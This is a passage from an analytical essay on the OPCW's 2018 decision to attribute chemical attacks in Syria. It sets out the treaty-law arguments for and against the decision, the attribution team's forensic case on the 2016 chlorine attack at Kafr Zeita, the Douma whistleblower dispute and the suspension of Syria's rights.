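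Neither Article VIII nor Article XV specifies who decides whether a proposal is an amendment. Article VIII has a rule for disputes over whether a question is one of substance or procedure, but no equivalent for disputes over amendments. In June 2018 the sponsors presented their text as a decision, and the Conference voted on it as one. The majority thus settled the classification in its own favour, and opponents could only protest.

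### The governments' objections

Georgy Kalamanov, a deputy minister who led the Russian delegation, protested straight after the vote. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), he argued that the Conference, the Council and the Secretariat all lacked a mandate to attribute violations. The Conference has only the powers the treaty gives it, and in his view it could not enlarge them by voting. He also objected that the Conference had endorsed the findings of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which did not report to the OPCW, even though the Security Council had taken no decision on them.

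The principle behind this is sound. Lawyers call an act ultra vires when it exceeds the powers a treaty gives to an organisation or one of its organs. States consent to a particular text, and their consent would mean little if two-thirds of those voting could later rewrite that text. Small states have at least as much reason to care about this as Russia, because they seldom get their way by pressure.

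Kalamanov also complained that the decision created obligations that members had not accepted when they joined. Paragraph 10 instructs the Secretariat and does not order any government to do anything. But under Article VII of the Convention, members undertake to cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions, so each function the Conference adds widens that commitment, and members must also help pay for the new function.

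India reached the same conclusion as Russia for a different reason. Rajamony called paragraphs 10 and 20 "tantamount to an amendment" because the general scheme of the Convention did not foresee such a role for the Secretariat. He warned that governments could exploit the Director-General's office for partisan ends. India repeated the point in November 2018, saying that an Amendment Conference "should not have been circumvented", according to the Embassy of India's *India's two Explanations of Vote in the 23rd session* (2018).

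Ecuador's Bucheli sought a wider safeguard, asking members to decide by consensus on anything that implied an amendment "or that could imply" one. The Convention contains no such rule. Under Article VIII, members must seek consensus but may vote if they fail to reach it, and under Article XV, actual amendments go to a separate conference. Ecuador's proposal is best understood as advice on how to make the new mandate legitimate. As a legal requirement, it would have given every member a veto over any decision that the member could plausibly describe as implying an amendment.

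### Whether the Secretariat could take on the task

Orakhelashvili made the fullest legal case against the decision, and it is narrower than Russia's. He accepts that attribution can fall within the OPCW's competence, because Article VIII(1) broadly defines the organisation's purpose as ensuring that members implement the Convention. He objects to the choice of organ for the task.

Orakhelashvili argues that the treaty gives the Secretariat a modest role. It carries out verification, prepares budgets and reports, and assists the Conference, the Council and individual members. If it doubts a state's compliance and cannot resolve those doubts with that state, Article VIII(40) requires it to inform the Council. He argues that the June decision reverses this order by sending the question of responsibility back to the Secretariat. He concludes that the investigators' work is ultra vires (beyond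 legal authority), that its costs are not valid OPCW expenses, and that members need not cooperate with the team or accept its findings.

The sponsors anticipated the dispute and listed their legal grounds in the preamble to the decision, which the OPCW published with it. They relied mainly on these paragraphs of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention:

| Paragraph | What it provides | What it adds to the defence |
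|---|---|---|
| 19 | The Conference may take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, and considers the powers and functions of the Secretariat | The Conference may decide what the Secretariat does |
| 20 | The Conference oversees implementation, promotes the treaty's purpose and reviews compliance | Members need to know who broke the ban on use |
| 37 | The Secretariat carries out verification, other functions under the Convention, and functions "delegated to it by the Conference" | The Secretariat can receive tasks from the Conference |
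| 40 | The Secretariat informs the Council of unresolved doubts about compliance | The Secretariat already reports on possible violations |

The delegation clause in paragraph 37 is the most useful text for the defence of the decision. It comes after the functions that the Convention itself assigns to the Secretariat, so it must cover at least some tasks that the Convention does not assign. Oddly, the sponsors did not quote it. Their preamble recalls paragraph 37 only for its reference to verification, which is a weaker basis for the decision. Orakhelashvili quotes the clause, but he regards determining responsibility as outside the Secretariat's powers almost by definition, and does not explain why the Conference could not delegate fact-finding.

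An organ can delegate only functions that it has. The Conference has a duty to review compliance, and Article I forbids states to use chemical weapons. Members cannot judge whether a state has obeyed that ban without learning whether its forces carried out an attack. This reasoning applies less clearly when an armed group carried out the attack, because the group has not joined the treaty and the Conference does not review its compliance. But investigators cannot know in advance who was responsible, and a finding against an armed group may clear a government.

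Sossai (2019), in *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*, also treats the question as one of interpretation. He describes the earlier fact-finding missions, then considers the legal basis for reading the Convention as allowing the OPCW to identify perpetrators, in Syria and elsewhere. On that approach, members need to amend the Convention only if its existing text cannot support that role.

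The defence also depends on a distinction between finding facts and judging a state. Paragraph 11 of the decision leaves cases of non-compliance to the Executive Council. When the team's first report appeared in 2020, the Director-General said the team had received no new legal authority and could not make final findings on compliance, according to the Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020).

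In practice the distinction is small, because if investigators find that a country's air force dropped sarin, little remains for anyone to judge. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the report as the Secretariat's first formal charge that a State Party had used chemical weapons. India had reason to worry about an investigator who also acts as judge, even though the Secretariat cannot impose a penalty.

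Orakhelashvili thinks the Conference could arguably have set up arrangements for attribution itself, because it has a general duty of oversight and Article VIII(21)(f) lets it create subsidiary organs. He doubts that such a body would have had adequate investigative powers or procedural safeguards, but the Conference could have created it by the same two-thirds majority. If the decision's only fault was choosing the Secretariat, the Conference could have fixed it by wording the decision differently, and Russia would still have had no veto.

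His criticism of the safeguards is harder to answer. If the Secretariat blamed the wrong party, rejecting its finding would be a matter of substance, requiring two-thirds of the votes in the Conference or 28 of the 41 votes in the Council. A mistaken report could stand because too few governments agreed to reject it. The Council supervises the Secretariat, and the Conference can renew the Director-General's four-year term only once, but neither control provides an appeal against a particular finding. This is a weakness in the design of the June decision, though it does not show that the Conference lacked the power to adopt it.

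### Possession and use

Orakhelashvili also argues that verification is about whether a state has truthfully declared the chemical weapons it holds, while attribution is about whether it used them in a particular conflict. A finding that Syria used sarin implies that it had kept undeclared sarin, and he thinks the OPCW should first have established that through verification. The June decision does contain this kind of inference, since it concludes that Syria had not declared all its weapons.

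The Chemical Weapons Convention does not separate use from possession as sharply as Orakhelashvili does when he limits verification to possession. Article I bans both. Part XI of the Verification Annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, gives inspectors a right of access to any area that an attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. They may take samples, collect munition fragments, and interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. The annex has the same legal force as the Convention's articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Orakhelashvili does not deal with these provisions.

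The treaty also does not require inspectors to prove that a state has a hidden stockpile before they investigate an attack. Evidence from an attack may be the first sign that the stockpile exists. Orakhelashvili also cites Article VIII(5), which requires the OPCW to verify in the least intrusive manner possible, but that provision limits the methods of verification, not its subject.

In Part XI, paragraph 26 comes closest to attribution. Inspectors must include in their report any information they collect "that might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used", such as impurities in a sample. The sponsors of the June decision cited this paragraph in the preamble and took the reference to the weapons' origin in the decision's paragraph 10 from it.

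The decision borrows wording from paragraph 26 but goes beyond it in several ways. A weapon's origin can differ from its user, because an armed group might capture a government's sarin. Paragraph 26 also covers only what inspectors happen to learn while investigating whether an attack took place, and does not direct them to look for the culprit. Part XI calls for a final report within 30 days of the team's return, whereas paragraph 10 sets no deadline. Part XI also covers investigations that begin with a request for a challenge inspection under Article IX or for assistance under Article X. No state had made such a request over Syria, and the Fact-Finding Mission had a different legal basis.

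Paragraph 26 therefore cannot authorise the June decision by itself. But it shows that the negotiators considered the source of a chemical weapon a proper subject for an OPCW report. Combined with the Conference's power to delegate, it makes the decision look more like an extension of existing work than a new kind of activity.

Orakhelashvili also implies that if attribution were essential to the Convention, the OPCW would have taken it up during earlier decades of chemical attacks, such as those in Iraq in the early 1990s. This example fails because the OPCW did not exist before the Convention entered into force in 1997. His stronger point is that the negotiators never wrote attribution into the treaty. The omission could mean that they rejected the task, or that they expected a state under investigation to be the obvious suspect.

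### The Security Council's prerogative

Russia also objected on grounds that did not depend on whether the text was an amendment. Kalamanov argued that only the UN Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is one of the most important parts of that power. Alexander Shulgin, the Russian ambassador to the OPCW, told reporters that no international body other than the Security Council should assign responsibility, according to Euronews' *Chemical weapons watchdog wins right to blame* (2018).

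Russia's argument that the UN Charter reserves attribution for the Security Council does not fit well with Kalamanov's statement that members could give the OPCW the task by amending the Convention. If the Charter does reserve attribution for the Council, amending a different treaty could not transfer it, so Russia could not consistently hold both positions.

The claim that the Security Council has a monopoly is the weaker of the two. The UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security, as the June decision acknowledges, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, has held that primary does not mean exclusive. Only the Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, but naming an attacker imposes nothing. The UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry had already blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks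 without the Security Council's permission. Even Orakhelashvili accepts that a mechanism to establish liability is not an enforcement measure and does not inherently belong to the Security Council.

Under the Convention, the OPCW should also form its own view before it turns to the UN. Article VIII(36) requires the Executive Council, in grave and urgent cases, to bring a matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council, "including relevant information and conclusions". The Council's 41 member governments would draw those conclusions, not the Secretariat, which gives some support to India's complaint about the balance between the organs. But the provision still shows that the OPCW need not wait for the Security Council to decide who has broken the treaty.

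Orakhelashvili points out that the Security Council can bind states in a way that no OPCW organ can. Resolution 2235, for example, obliged Syria to give the Joint Investigative Mechanism full access. He thinks this limit on the OPCW may explain why the negotiators left attribution out of the treaty. He compares the OPCW to the UN General Assembly, which also cannot bind states and gave its evidence-gathering body for Syria no power to prosecute or judge anyone.

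A lack of power to compel cooperation makes an investigation harder but not unlawful. Despite its formal powers, the Mechanism had not visited Khan Shaykhun. The passage of resolution 2235 that Orakhelashvili quotes also requires Syria to cooperate fully with the OPCW and its Director-General, as well as with the Mechanism. That duty arguably continued after the Mechanism closed, although Russia was very unlikely to help the Security Council enforce it.

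### Two opinions of the International Court of Justice

Both sides can draw on advisory opinions, which the Court gives on legal questions at the request of authorised international bodies. These opinions carry authority but do not bind states.

In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the Court considered whether the costs of peacekeeping in Egypt and the Congo were expenses of the United Nations. Some members, including the Soviet Union, had refused to pay, partly because they thought the operations exceeded the powers of the organs that had authorised them. Although the Charter does not mention peacekeeping forces, the Court advised that the costs were valid UN expenses. It presumed that an action appropriate to one of the UN's stated purposes was within its powers. This reasoning supports the doctrine of implied powers, under which an organisation may do what its tasks require even if its founding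 treaty does not list it.

Defenders of the June decision can argue from this that finding out who used chemical weapons serves the Convention's central purpose. Orakhelashvili reads the opinion more strictly, as allowing an unlisted activity only if it is the same kind as one the treaty expressly gives to the organ. Peacekeeping met that test because the Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council promote the peaceful adjustment of disputes, and he finds nothing comparable in the Convention for attribution. His conclusion depends on limiting verification to possession. If Part XI counts as verification, investigating who carried out an attack is similar in kind to investigating whether it happened.

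The Court also wrote in 1962 that an expense is not necessarily invalid because the wrong organ took the action. Orakhelashvili answers that the UN's principal organs are equals, whereas the OPCW has a hierarchy. He adds that the General Assembly had approved money for particular operations, while the Conference gave its Secretariat a "blank cheque". On money, the OPCW decision compares better with the UN case than he suggests. As he records, the Conference approved a 2019 budget that covered the new work, and voluntary contributions were to provide about €1.3 million more.

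The Court set a limit in a 1996 opinion, when it declined to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful, so the question fell outside its work. The Court added that whether a vote followed the correct procedure and whether the organization had the power to take the decision are "two separate issues".

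Under that distinction, winning two-thirds of the votes does not prove that the June decision was valid. The rest of the opinion helps the opponents less, because attribution bears directly on the OPCW's main task, while the legality of nuclear weapons did not bear directly on the WHO's. Doctors can treat the victims of a nuclear explosion without knowing whether it was legal, but the OPCW's members cannot establish whether a state obeyed a ban on chemical weapons without knowing whether that state used them.

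On balance, the treaty's text supports the decision. The Conference must review compliance, it may delegate functions to the Secretariat, and the treaty already contains rules for investigating attacks. The opponents' best evidence is that the negotiators listed the Secretariat's duties in detail and did not include identifying who was responsible for an attack. A court could reasonably give that omission more weight, particularly if it concluded that the team was judging states as well as finding facts.

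### Why no court has ruled

Russia could not challenge the decision in any court on its own. Only states can be parties to contentious cases at the International Court of Justice, so Russia could not have sued the OPCW there. Article XIV of the Convention lets members refer a dispute with one another to the Court, but only by mutual consent. Britain or another supporter of the decision would have had to agree to defend the decision there.

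The other possibility was an advisory opinion. Article XIV lets either the Conference or the Executive Council request one on a legal question within the scope of the OPCW's activities, if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The opponents did not have enough votes to make the request. The most they won in 2018 was 30 votes, for a Russian-Chinese proposal in November to set up a working group, and 82 members voted against it. The majority could have tried to make the request but had little reason to risk its new mandate.

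The General Assembly and the Security Council can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the OPCW. Russia would have needed a majority in the Assembly, and Britain, France or the United States might have vetoed a request in the Security Council. No request reached the Court by any of these routes. An opinion might not have ended the dispute, since the Soviet Union still refused to pay for the peacekeeping operations after the Court's 1962 advisory opinion went against it.

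### Whether practice has settled the point

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules of interpretation, requires interpreters to take account of later practice under a treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning. The OPCW has accumulated a good deal of practice since 2018, but that practice has not established such agreement.

In November 2018 the Conference adopted the 2019 budget by 99 votes to 27. More governments voted for this budget, which funded the OPCW's attribution work, than had voted for the June decision. But a vote for the budget is weak evidence that a government thought the treaty allowed the decision, because the budget also paid for ordinary inspections. India abstained, citing its "abiding support for the OPCW", but maintained that attribution needed a treaty amendment.

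India's position then became more practical. In March 2019 it repeated that the decision had upset the balance of the Convention, but it also insisted that the team must be accountable to States Parties, report to the Council and the Conference, and comply with the treaty (India, 2019). India had opposed the team's creation, and setting conditions for its conduct did not amount to accepting that the Conference had the power to create it.

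The review conference of late 2018 was the forum best suited to reaching agreement, but it too ended without a consensus document, partly because of disputes about attribution (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). The majority has continued to act without consensus. In July 2020 the Executive Council based a decision on the team's first report. In 2021 the Conference voted on whether the Convention allows police to spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, another disputed point of interpretation, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

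Persistent objections limit the legal effect of such votes. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled in a case between Australia and Japan. It held that resolutions the International Whaling Commission had adopted without Japan's support did not establish an agreement among all the parties on what the whaling treaty meant. Russia can make the same argument about the June decision as long as it keeps objecting.

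In October 2025 Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Executive Council that any attribution went beyond the Convention, and that the 2018 decision had in any case concerned only Syria, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). At the Conference's next session, the UK government assumed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* that the OPCW would go on attributing attacks in Syria.

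## How the investigators reach a finding

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019, while governments were still arguing over whether the treaty allowed attribution. The team has published five reports. In four of them it held Syrian government forces responsible, and in one the Islamic State.

### What the team may and may not do

The fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) issued on 21 January, describes the team's task as identifying the individuals, groups and governments "directly or indirectly involved" in a chemical attack. The team establishes facts that governments and prosecutors can use. It cannot find anyone guilty of a crime or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention.

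Member states vote on how to respond to the team's conclusions, not on the conclusions themselves. A state that dislikes a finding can denounce it but cannot block or change it through a vote.

### How it chooses and builds a case

The team's mandate covers some 33 incidents, according to *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* (Masterson, 2020). The team chooses among them by the severity of the attack, the chemical involved, how much information is already available and how reliable it seems. It also considers whether the attack resembles others and how credible the witnesses seem. These criteria favour attacks that left good evidence, so the five reports are not a representative sample of chemical attacks in Syria.

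The investigators cannot compel anyone to talk to them or hand over documents. They can remind States Parties of their duty to cooperate under Article VII. But Bashar al-Assad's government, in power until December 2024, refused them entry and did not answer their requests. In its first report, the team decided not to draw any inference from this silence, according to al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria*.

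The team includes staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups and hires outside specialists. It hired nine for its fifth report, and sought experts who had not worked on the incident before. The OPCW's laboratory divides samples, adds control samples and sends them under seal to two designated laboratories, which analyse them separately. The team does not pay organisations that help it find witnesses, and does not approach a witness if it believes that contact would endanger them.

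The team names a perpetrator only when it has "reasonable grounds", which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which many criminal courts require. The team weighs all the evidence together, so it can reach a finding even if one part of the evidence is incomplete.

The team uses the same standard in every case, as other international commissions of inquiry do, so the phrase indicates neither doubt nor confidence about a particular attack. Critics misread it in a document that the United Nations (2020) circulated, where they called the first report biased and technically unconvincing and argued that its wording showed the team was "unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". Readers have to follow the reasoning in each case to learn whether the evidence barely met the standard or went far beyond it.

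### The attack on Kafr Zeita

Kafr Zeita lies about 30 kilometres north of the city of Hama. Opposition groups held the town from December 2012 until August 2019. In late August 2016 they began an offensive towards Hama to relieve their allies in Aleppo, and by September they held villages within 13 kilometres of Hama airbase.

On the evening of 1 October 2016, people in a valley near the town heard a helicopter and then an impact, but not the loud explosion of an ordinary barrel bomb. A smell like chlorine cleaning products spread through the valley. Fighters used the caves there as command posts, and medical staff ran an underground hospital about 300 metres from the point of impact. Nobody died, but the team identified 62 people with symptoms that fitted chlorine exposure, and two hospitals treated 35 of them.

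The Fact-Finding Mission concluded in January 2022 that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon. The team opened its own inquiry in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack. It reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements (29 of which the Mission had already taken) and results from 13 samples.

The investigators began with four explanations. An aircraft might have dropped the chlorine, or someone might have fired or released it from the ground. Opponents of the government might have released a chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. Or they might have used no chemical, planted an empty commercial cylinder and filmed people pretending to be ill.

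### Evidence from the cylinder

The main physical evidence was a yellow steel cylinder 1.37 metres long. Stamps on its head show that a Chinese company made it in 2001 to hold chlorine. First responders photographed it the morning after the attack, but the Fact-Finding Mission did not receive it until 12 April 2017, so other people held it for six months. Because of this gap, a munitions specialist compared the cylinder with authenticated photographs from 2 October 2016 and concluded that it was the same one.

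The photographs also show a metal fin and strap near the point of impact. The specialist judged that they came from a cradle that made the cylinder fall nose first, so that its top was more likely to break. The valve's protective cap was missing, but the threads that hold it were undamaged, which suggests that someone had removed the cap beforehand.

In October 2024 the team took twelve samples from the cylinder: six of rust, four of paint and two of brass from the broken valve. The Fact-Finding Mission had already collected a thirteenth sample. Chlorine leaves chloride behind when it corrodes steel, and the laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in the rust at the cylinder's neck as in the rust on its body. The team also commissioned research that identified a chemical formed when chlorine reacts with this type of paint. That chemical was 21 times as concentrated near the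 neck as further down, and both results are consistent with gas escaping from the top.

The most specific result came from the brass valve. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that its broken surface had turned red-brown. A forensic laboratory exposed similar brass to three substances. Chlorine gas turned it red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in 24 hours. The test helps distinguish chlorine gas from bleach, which leaves some of the same traces and is easy to buy.

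### From the impact to the aircraft

A ballistics expert simulated the cylinder striking rocky ground. It had to hit at about 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope, to produce the bulge in its nose. An object falling from rest needs more than 700 metres to reach that speed. The sides of the valley are 20 to 30 metres high, so a cylinder pushed off the top would have reached about 24 metres per second at most. The Fact-Finding Mission had found no trace of explosives that could have caused the damage instead.

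A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops from aircraft. Three kinds of flight matched the damage:

| Aircraft | Speed | Height of drop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow helicopter | 10 metres per second | More than 800 metres |
| Fast helicopter | 70 metres per second | More than 550 metres |
| Aeroplane | 110 metres per second | No more than 150 metres |

The aeroplane would have had to fly unusually low and slowly, on a path that did not fit the witnesses' accounts. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The team concluded from the munition's size and weight that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17, a transport type that both the Syrian and Russian air forces flew in Syria.

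The opposition groups had no crewed aircraft, and only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace over the town. The team had no information that anyone but the Syrian air force operated this helicopter, or that any other State Party took part in the attack.

The case for a particular airbase is weaker. Thirteen bases were within range. The team excluded six held by opposition groups, one too close to the front, and two with no Mi-8/17s. It chose Hama from the remaining four based largely on witness accounts, including those of at least five spotters, who tracked aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people of raids. But the spotter network around Hama was new and not yet fully working. The team also received recordings of alleged radio calls between the pilot and Hama, but could not authenticate them.

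The flight records, if anything, count against the finding. In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team Hama airbase's records for the day of the attack, which list no Mi-8/17 taking off at a suitable time. Experts told the team that Syrian forces could well have left a chemical mission out of the official log. That is plausible, but it makes the log a poor test, because the missing entry hardly weakened the finding even though a matching one would have supported it.

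The report also leaves a discrepancy about the time of the attack unexplained. The team placed the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, relying on 18 witnesses and a social media alert from 19:17. But at least 14 witnesses described a yellow cloud in the light of the setting sun, and the report gives sunset as 18:16. Witnesses may have misremembered the light, since the team interviewed some of them years later. The discrepancy does not affect the chemical or ballistic evidence.

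### Whether someone staged the attack

The Assad government had repeatedly blamed its opponents for staging chemical attacks. To stage this one with an empty commercial cylinder, they would have had to imitate the damage from a high-speed impact without explosives and apply several chemicals so that the traces faded in the right way from the cylinder's neck to its body. The team judged this highly unlikely.

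The team tested whether the cylinder at Kafr Zeita could have come from an earlier attack by looking again at the colour of its brass valve. After a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib in 2018, the brass valve was red-brown within 12 hours but had visibly corroded when investigators photographed it 14 days later. The Kafr Zeita valve was still red-brown, so its contact with chlorine was recent, and the team knew of no other attack nearby that could have supplied the cylinder.

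The impact evidence is the strongest, because it counts against any account in which someone carried the cylinder to the valley. The argument from the munition's design is less convincing. Kafr Zeita was the first known attack with this type of finned cradle, which appeared again in later attacks. The team reasoned that anyone framing the government would have copied a munition the government already used, and could not have foreseen which design it would adopt. But the evidence that Syrian forces adopted this design comes largely from the team's own earlier reports, so the argument will not persuade anyone who rejects those reports.

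Syria had argued that releasing gas in an open valley would have served no military purpose. The location makes that doubtful. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air and sinks into low places. The cylinder struck beside two ventilation openings of a cave system that fighters were using, on an almost windless evening.

The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder while under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. It had information that the military's General Command had delegated to field commanders the authority to use chlorine, but could not establish who ordered this attack. The OPCW blacked out the commanders' names in the published version.

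This was the team's first investigation with Syrian cooperation and access to the country. Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new government promised unrestricted access. Investigators went to Syria in June and September 2025, but security and logistical problems kept them from reaching Kafr Zeita. They judged that a visit would have added little so long after the attack. The new authorities included Assad's former opponents, who had reason to want his forces blamed. But the flight records they handed over did not support the accusation, which makes it less likely that they had tailored the evidence.

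### The five reports

| Attack | Chemical | Whom the team held responsible | Report | Time since attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on 24 and 30 March, chlorine on 25 March | Syrian air force | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
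| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The delays have grown partly because the team moved on to older attacks, and partly because it must wait for the Fact-Finding Mission to confirm that someone used a chemical weapon. The team's own work takes less time than these delays suggest. Its first report came out ten months after it started, and the inquiries into Douma and Kafr Zeita each took about two years.

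The chemical also affects how the team can attribute an attack. Sarin can contain traces of how it was made. Masterson explains that investigators linked the sarin used at Ltamenah to Syria's stockpile partly through an impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride, that the OPCW regards as a marker of Syrian production. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial product, so the team must rely more on the munition and how it reached the target. At Saraqib, for instance, it concluded that a military helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, which affected at least 12 people, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021).

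The team has also traced responsibility further up the chain of command in some cases than in others. It concluded that the Ltamenah attacks required orders from the highest levels of the Syrian military. At Kafr Zeita, it traced responsibility no higher than the unit that controlled the helicopter.

### The dispute over Douma

Douma is the most contested of the five cases because two former OPCW inspectors challenged the Fact-Finding Mission's earlier report on it.

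Ian Henderson studied two yellow gas cylinders at the site. One lay on a bed below a hole in the roof, and the other on a balcony above a hole into the room below. In a 15-page assessment that leaked in May 2019, he argued that someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air, which implied that rebels had staged the attack. Henderson later appeared by video at a meeting that Russia convened at the UN, according to al-bab's *Russia steps up its campaign to discredit OPCW investigations*.

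The OPCW answered that his assessment touched on who was responsible, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and told him to give it to the new attribution team. This account comes from al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), an article strongly critical of both inspectors. The OPCW's answer is only partly convincing, because whether the cylinders fell from the air also bears on whether anyone used them as weapons, which the Mission was meant to determine.

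The other inspector, Brendan Whelan, was the main author of the first draft of the Douma report. Whelan (2026) objects that the final version, from March 2019, omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also left out evidence that certain chlorinated compounds were no more abundant at the site than in the natural environment. He believes this material would have reversed the report's conclusions. Yet he writes that his letter of protest to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, concerned bias in the investigation and did not dispute that a chemical attack might have happened.

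Whelan tried repeatedly to meet Arias and failed. He later learned, from papers the OPCW gave to a tribunal, that Arias's chief of cabinet had passed on an instruction "to not engage with this person".

Whelan's draft ran to more than 100 pages. The OPCW maintains that it held back parts of the draft for further analysis, and that he and his colleagues had agreed in writing to the shorter interim report. According to al-bab, the final report addressed most of the material that Whelan's supporters said the OPCW had suppressed. Arias told member states that the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and that they had incomplete information about the investigation. Whelan had left the OPCW six months before the final report appeared.

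An OPCW inquiry into the leaks interviewed 29 witnesses. In February 2020 it accused both Henderson and Whelan of deliberately breaching confidentiality, though it found too little evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's paper. The inquiry examined the handling of confidential information, so it did not settle whether the inspectors were right about the chemistry or the cylinders.

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from the OPCW and other international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal ruled that the OPCW had denied him due process. *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a page by Almassian that is sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the tribunal set aside the disciplinary decisions and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. Almassian and al-bab agree that the judges did not decide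 what had happened in Douma.

Whelan claims a wider victory because he thinks the OPCW confirmed during the case that it had withheld critical evidence. ScheerPost (2026), which republished his article, reports that the OPCW admitted concealing that it had consulted German experts and what they said. If that is accurate, member states received a report without knowing that experts had disputed a central part of it. That would be a serious failing in an organisation whose members rely on its staff to establish the facts. It would not show that anyone staged the attack, because doubts about the cause of death do not explain how the cylinders got there.

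The attribution team took up the case in January 2021. Arias stressed in an OPCW statement (2023) on the resulting third report that the team had done its own investigation beyond the Fact-Finding Mission's work. According to CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*, the team concluded that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on two apartment buildings, killing 43 named people. This finding contradicts Henderson's account of how the cylinders arrived and the German toxicologists' view of the cause of death, as Whelan describes it.

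Some of the physical evidence from Douma resembles that from Kafr Zeita. In its fifth report, the team recalled that the Douma cylinders lacked their protective valve caps and travelled in cradles, one of which came off on impact. A cylinder that someone had carried upstairs would not have needed a cradle to steady its fall, although a careful forger could have added one.

The third report is a better answer to the inspectors than the leak inquiry was, because it dealt with the attack itself. But the team belongs to the Secretariat, whose work the inspectors had criticised, so this was not an outside review. Arias, who heads the Secretariat, had already told member states that the inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

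## What happened after the findings

In April 2020, the team published its first report, on the three attacks at Ltamenah. The Secretariat could not penalise Syria for them, because only the member states can respond to a breach of the Convention. The member states responded in stages over the next three and a half years, but Bashar al-Assad's government met none of their demands.

### Ninety days to declare hidden weapons

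Under Article VIII(36) of the Convention, the Executive Council can ask a state to correct a problem with its compliance by a deadline. If the state does not, the Council can recommend further action to the Conference. In July 2020, forty delegations proposed that the Council make such a request of Syria.

The Trench quotes the three demands, which Syria had 90 days to meet. Syria had to declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons that hit Ltamenah. It had to declare every chemical weapon it still possessed, including sarin, the ingredients of sarin, and chlorine not held for a permitted purpose. It also had to resolve the gaps in its original stockpile declaration. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) counts 19 such issues outstanding at the time. The Council also ordered the Secretariat to inspect the Shayrat and Hama airbases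 twice a year.

The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) records 29 votes for the request, 3 against and 9 abstentions. The request needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained. Russia had presented a joint statement on the team's report on behalf of 19 governments, but only three of them (China, Iran and Russia) had seats on the Council. The margin had been thinner in November 2016, when a text on the findings of the Joint Investigative Mechanism received exactly 28 votes, with 4 against and 9 abstentions, according to a Reuters story that Zaman al-Wasl carried.

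The Director-General reported on 14 October 2020 that Syria had completed none of the measures. The Trench argued that Syria had to choose between admitting to major lies and continuing to tell them, which assumes the team was right. A wrongly accused government could not have met the first demand, because it would have had no such sites to declare. But the third demand concerned discrepancies that OPCW staff had been examining since 2014, and Syria could have worked on those without admitting to any attack.

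### The first suspension

Under Article XII(2), if a state misses a deadline set by the Council, the Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights "until it undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations". Members could therefore punish Syria for failing to act on the Council's request, which was easier to establish than who had bombed Ltamenah.

France led the effort, and 46 delegations supported a draft in November 2020. The pandemic had split the Conference's session in two, so the Conference did not vote until 21 April 2021. By then the team had also published its report on Saraqib. Talks on a consensus text failed, and the Conference adopted the draft by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions (OPCW, 2021). The draft needed 68 votes. No member had lost rights in this way since the OPCW began work in 1997.

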